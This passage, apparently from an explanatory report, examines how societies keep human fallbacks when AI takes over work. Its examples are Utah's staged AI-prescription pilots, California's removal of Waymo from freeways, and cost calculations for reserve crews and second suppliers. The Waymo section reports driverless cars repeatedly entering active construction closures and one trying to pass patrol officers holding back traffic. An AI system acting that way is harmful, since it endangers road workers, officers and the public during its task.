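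This advice is voluntary and aimed at a temporary fallback. CISA and its partners set no minimum number of trained staff and no schedule of manual drills. In their worked example, an AI system predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, and it succeeds if downtime falls by 25 per cent, maintenance costs fall by 15 per cent and the equipment becomes 10 per cent more effective. A company could meet all these targets while its engineers forgot how to judge a generator's condition for themselves.

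None of the three sets of rules ensures full restoration. This is understandable, since few legislators would make a company pay indefinitely to remain able to return to a method it has just replaced.

### Utah lets AI prescribe acne treatment

In October 2026 Utah approved a pilot that lets AI issue initial prescriptions (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Nolla Health, the company involved, says Utah is the first American state to allow this. Adults scan their faces with the company's app and answer questions, and the system chooses from a list of approved creams and other topical treatments. It can't prescribe tablets or treat severe acne.

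Doctors' supervision loosens in three stages. For the first 100 patients, two doctors independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). In the second stage, for up to 500 patients, the system prescribes directly and a doctor reviews every case afterwards. In the third, a doctor reviews a sample of cases, plus every case that involved a side effect or that the system referred to a person. ABC News reports that the sample is 10 per cent each month, while ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes weekly checks.

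The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To move on, Nolla needs 95 per cent agreement with the doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. A company that misses a benchmark stays at the same stage, however much time has passed.

These stages give better evidence than the phases of the Rogers network upgrade, because Nolla's system does the same job throughout and only the supervision changes. But 100 patients are too few to rule out rare harm. If treatment seriously harmed 3 per cent of patients, there would still be a 5 per cent chance of seeing no serious harm among the first 100. If 500 patients were treated without serious harm, a rate above about 0.6 per cent would be unlikely. That is probably good enough for acne cream, but it wouldn't be for a drug that could kill one patient in a thousand.

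Utah's permission is easy to withdraw, partly because it expires. An agreement lasts at most 12 months, and the state can extend it up to twice, by a year each time, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The office can also end an agreement at any time and for any reason, after which the old rule applies again. If officials do nothing, Utah goes back to human prescribing, whereas inaction on Loran left the United States without a fallback.

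The choice of treatment helps too. The office is less willing to test a use of AI if a wrong answer would do great harm or the harm would be hard to undo. A patient can stop using most acne creams. Doctors all over Utah are still treating acne, so a few hundred patients could easily go back to them.

In April 2026, Utah officials had to decide whether to use their power to stop an earlier pilot, run by a company called Doctronic, that lets AI renew existing prescriptions. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had heard about the agreement only after it was made, and 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) explains that the state refused a day later because a doctor was still approving every renewal.

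This was a reasonable answer, and the close supervision of the first stage gave both sides time to argue. The state later removed two drugs from the list, and it now requires 250 filled prescriptions for each group of medicines, rather than 250 in total, before Doctronic can leave the first stage. However, the officials deciding whether to stop the pilot were from the same office that had approved it, which may make them slow to admit a mistake.

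The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets either side terminate at any time, and Doctronic's exemption ends as soon as either side gives notice. Patients could lose the service immediately, without the transition period that a European bank's contract must include.

Utah's benchmarks all measure the AI's performance, not whether doctors could take the work back. This hardly matters with 500 patients. If AI wrote most of the state's acne prescriptions for ten years, Utah might still be able to cancel the permission in a day, but doctors might have too few appointments for the patients. Nolla hopes that dermatologists will spend the time they save on more complex cases. They would then keep their skills but have no free appointments for acne patients.

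### California takes Waymo off the freeways

On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo taxis entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near San Francisco, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's cars from freeways on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety".

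The department said Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered construction zones despite corrective measures, in a statement quoted in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Waymo replied that the incident on Highway 101 had caused no collisions or injuries. It also stopped using freeways elsewhere. Its cars had been using them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

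The reversal came six days after the incident on Highway 101. The department could act quickly because it could restrict Waymo's use of one kind of road without closing the whole service. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that it changed both of Waymo's permits, for carrying passengers and for driverless testing. Passengers could still take a Waymo through city streets, but the trip might be slow. A 20-mile journey takes about 18 minutes at 65 miles an hour and 48 minutes at 25.

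Waymo's freeway riders could drive themselves or take an ordinary taxi. People had never stopped driving on California's freeways, so returning Waymo's share of the traffic to them required no retraining or new equipment. Freeway trips went fully back to human drivers, and this was easy because Waymo had taken over only a small share of those trips.

Waymo halted freeway rides in California for the second time in 2026, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The company had resumed the rides after the first halt, then run into trouble again. A regulator can allow several attempts if each is easy to stop. A similar ban would do more harm in a city where driverless taxis were so convenient that many residents had sold their cars and the bus company had cut its routes.

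### What a fallback is worth

Utah and California got their fallbacks almost free because doctors and drivers were already doing the same work for other people. A power company that keeps crews and depots ready in case its AI fails has to pay for them. A hypothetical example gives a rough idea of how much would be worth spending on them.

Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year that the AI system will stop for three days, at a cost to the region of £100 million a day. A fallback that can do 40 per cent of the work avoids 40 per cent of the loss. Its average value per year is

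0.05 × 3 × £100 million × 0.4 = £6 million

Suppose there is also a 2 per cent chance each year that society will want the function back for good. Without the fallback, rebuilding would cost £80 million and take four years, with losses of £50 million in each. Avoiding this is worth

0.02 × (£80 million + 4 × £50 million) = £5.6 million

Together, the two risks justify spending up to £11.6 million a year. The second figure is generous, because it assumes the company could quickly and cheaply expand a fallback that has 40 per cent of normal capacity.

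These are losses to the whole region. If the company bears only a tenth of the cost of an outage, the temporary fallback is worth £0.6 million a year to it. The company would then close a fallback that cost £2 million a year, although closing it would lose the region £4 million a year on average. Australia has had a similar argument over who should fund cash transport.

The 40 per cent figure also needs checking. If the crews get out of practice and can do only 10 per cent of the work, the temporary fallback is worth £1.5 million a year, but the company may still be paying the same wages and rent. An annual exercise that kept them at 40 per cent would be worth £4.5 million a year and would show whether the figure was right.

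### Why the probabilities are the weak point

Engineers can estimate the cost of a depot fairly well, but nobody knows the two probabilities. The answer depends heavily on them.

| Yearly chance of a three-day outage | 0.5% chance of wanting the function back for good | 2% chance | 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | £2.6 million | £6.8 million | £15.2 million |
| 5% | £7.4 million | £11.6 million | £20.0 million |
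| 10% | £13.4 million | £17.6 million | £26.0 million |

A fallback that costs £10 million a year would be worth keeping in six of these nine cases, but a company can't quickly learn from experience which case it is in. The chance of getting through two years without an outage is 90 per cent if the yearly risk is 5 per cent, and 98 per cent if it is 1 per cent. A company whose AI has worked for two years has therefore learned very little about which risk it faces. Even at the higher risk, there is about a one-in-three chance of going 20 years without an outage.

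The chance of wanting to take a function back permanently is even harder to estimate, because it depends on politics, suppliers and how future AI systems behave. Past outages provide little evidence about any of these.

It may be easier to start from the cost. A fallback that costs £3 million a year pays for itself through outages alone if they happen at least once every 40 years, which is an annual risk of 2.5 per cent. Managers who can't agree whether the risk is 1 or 5 per cent may still agree on whether it is above 2.5.

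### The value of waiting

The calculation so far assumes that the choice to close the fallback is made once, using only what is known now. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area that nobody could later restore. They showed that if better information will arrive in time, keeping the area has extra value, even for an owner who doesn't mind taking risks, because the owner can still choose after learning more.

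Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). They compare the chance to make an irreversible investment with a financial option, which gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy something later. A company that invests now gives up the option to wait, so it should count the value of that option as part of the investment's cost.

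Suppose that closing a fallback saves a company £5 million in the first year and, if the AI proves reliable, a total of £50 million after that. There is an 80 per cent chance that the AI will prove reliable. If it doesn't, the company will have to rebuild the fallback for £100 million and will save nothing more. The company will know after a year whether the AI is reliable.

If the company closes the fallback now, it can expect to gain

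£5 million + 0.8 × £50 million − 0.2 × £100 million = £25 million

The company can expect to do better by waiting a year and closing the fallback only if the AI proves reliable. Its expected gain is then 0.8 × £50 million, or £40 million. By waiting, it gives up £5 million in savings but avoids an expected £20 million in rebuilding costs.

Waiting can only be worth the £5 million if the company learns something during the year. This argument supports trials designed to produce evidence, like Utah's, but does little to justify postponing decisions in general. It is also harder to apply to slow problems. A year might be enough to learn how often an AI system breaks down, but deskilling could take much longer to show.

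Keeping a fallback can also make it sensible to adopt AI sooner. A hospital that can return to its old method within a day needs less evidence before trying a promising system than a hospital that couldn't switch back.

### Two suppliers can fail together

A company might prefer to pay for a second AI supplier, which could take over nearly all the work immediately. If each supplier fails on 1 per cent of days and the failures are independent, both will be down on one day in 10,000 on average, or about once in 27 years. But if a tenth of the first supplier's failures have a cause that also stops the second, both will be down on average at least once every 1,000 days, or less than three years.

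Both suppliers may fail at once if they rent computers in the same data centre or use the same telecoms company, as Interac's duplicate circuits did. One attack may also work on both models. If one large supplier fails, its customers may rush to the other and overload it.

Suppose, in the earlier example, that four-fifths of the 5 per cent risk comes from failures of the first supplier alone. A second supplier that could do 90 per cent of the work would save £10.8 million a year on average, compared with £6 million for manual crews. Once the company had the second supplier, keeping the crews would save only about £1.2 million more, from outages that stopped both suppliers.

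The second supplier therefore protects better against ordinary failures. It doesn't help a society that wants people to do the work again, so it doesn't reduce the £5.6 million from that risk. The crews would also be worth more if shared failures lasted longer, which seems likely when many companies are waiting for the same repair.

### When to let a fallback go

A fallback can be a poor use of money. In the same example without a second supplier, the company might instead spend £6 million a year making the AI system more reliable. If that halved the chance of an outage, it would save £7.5 million a year, which is more than the crews save by making outages less severe. Customers would probably prefer fewer power cuts.

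Keeping a fallback can also be dangerous. An old control system kept for emergencies may have security flaws that nobody is fixing, and practising on live machinery can cause the kind of accident that operators are training to handle. A neglected fallback may be worse than none if managers take greater risks because they believe it works.

Sometimes the old method is worse and nobody is likely to want it back. Hardly anyone would pay to keep a reserve of operators who could connect telephone calls by hand. If the chance of wanting to take a function back permanently falls from 2 per cent a year to 0.2 per cent, the part of the fallback's value that comes from being able to do so falls from £5.6 million to £560,000.

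A company can let the crews go and still keep some of what it would need to rebuild. If manuals, spare parts and a legal right to use the old method reduced the cost of full restoration from £280 million to £180 million, they would be worth £2 million a year at the original 2 per cent risk. They would be almost no help in a three-day outage, because it would end before new staff had learned the old method.
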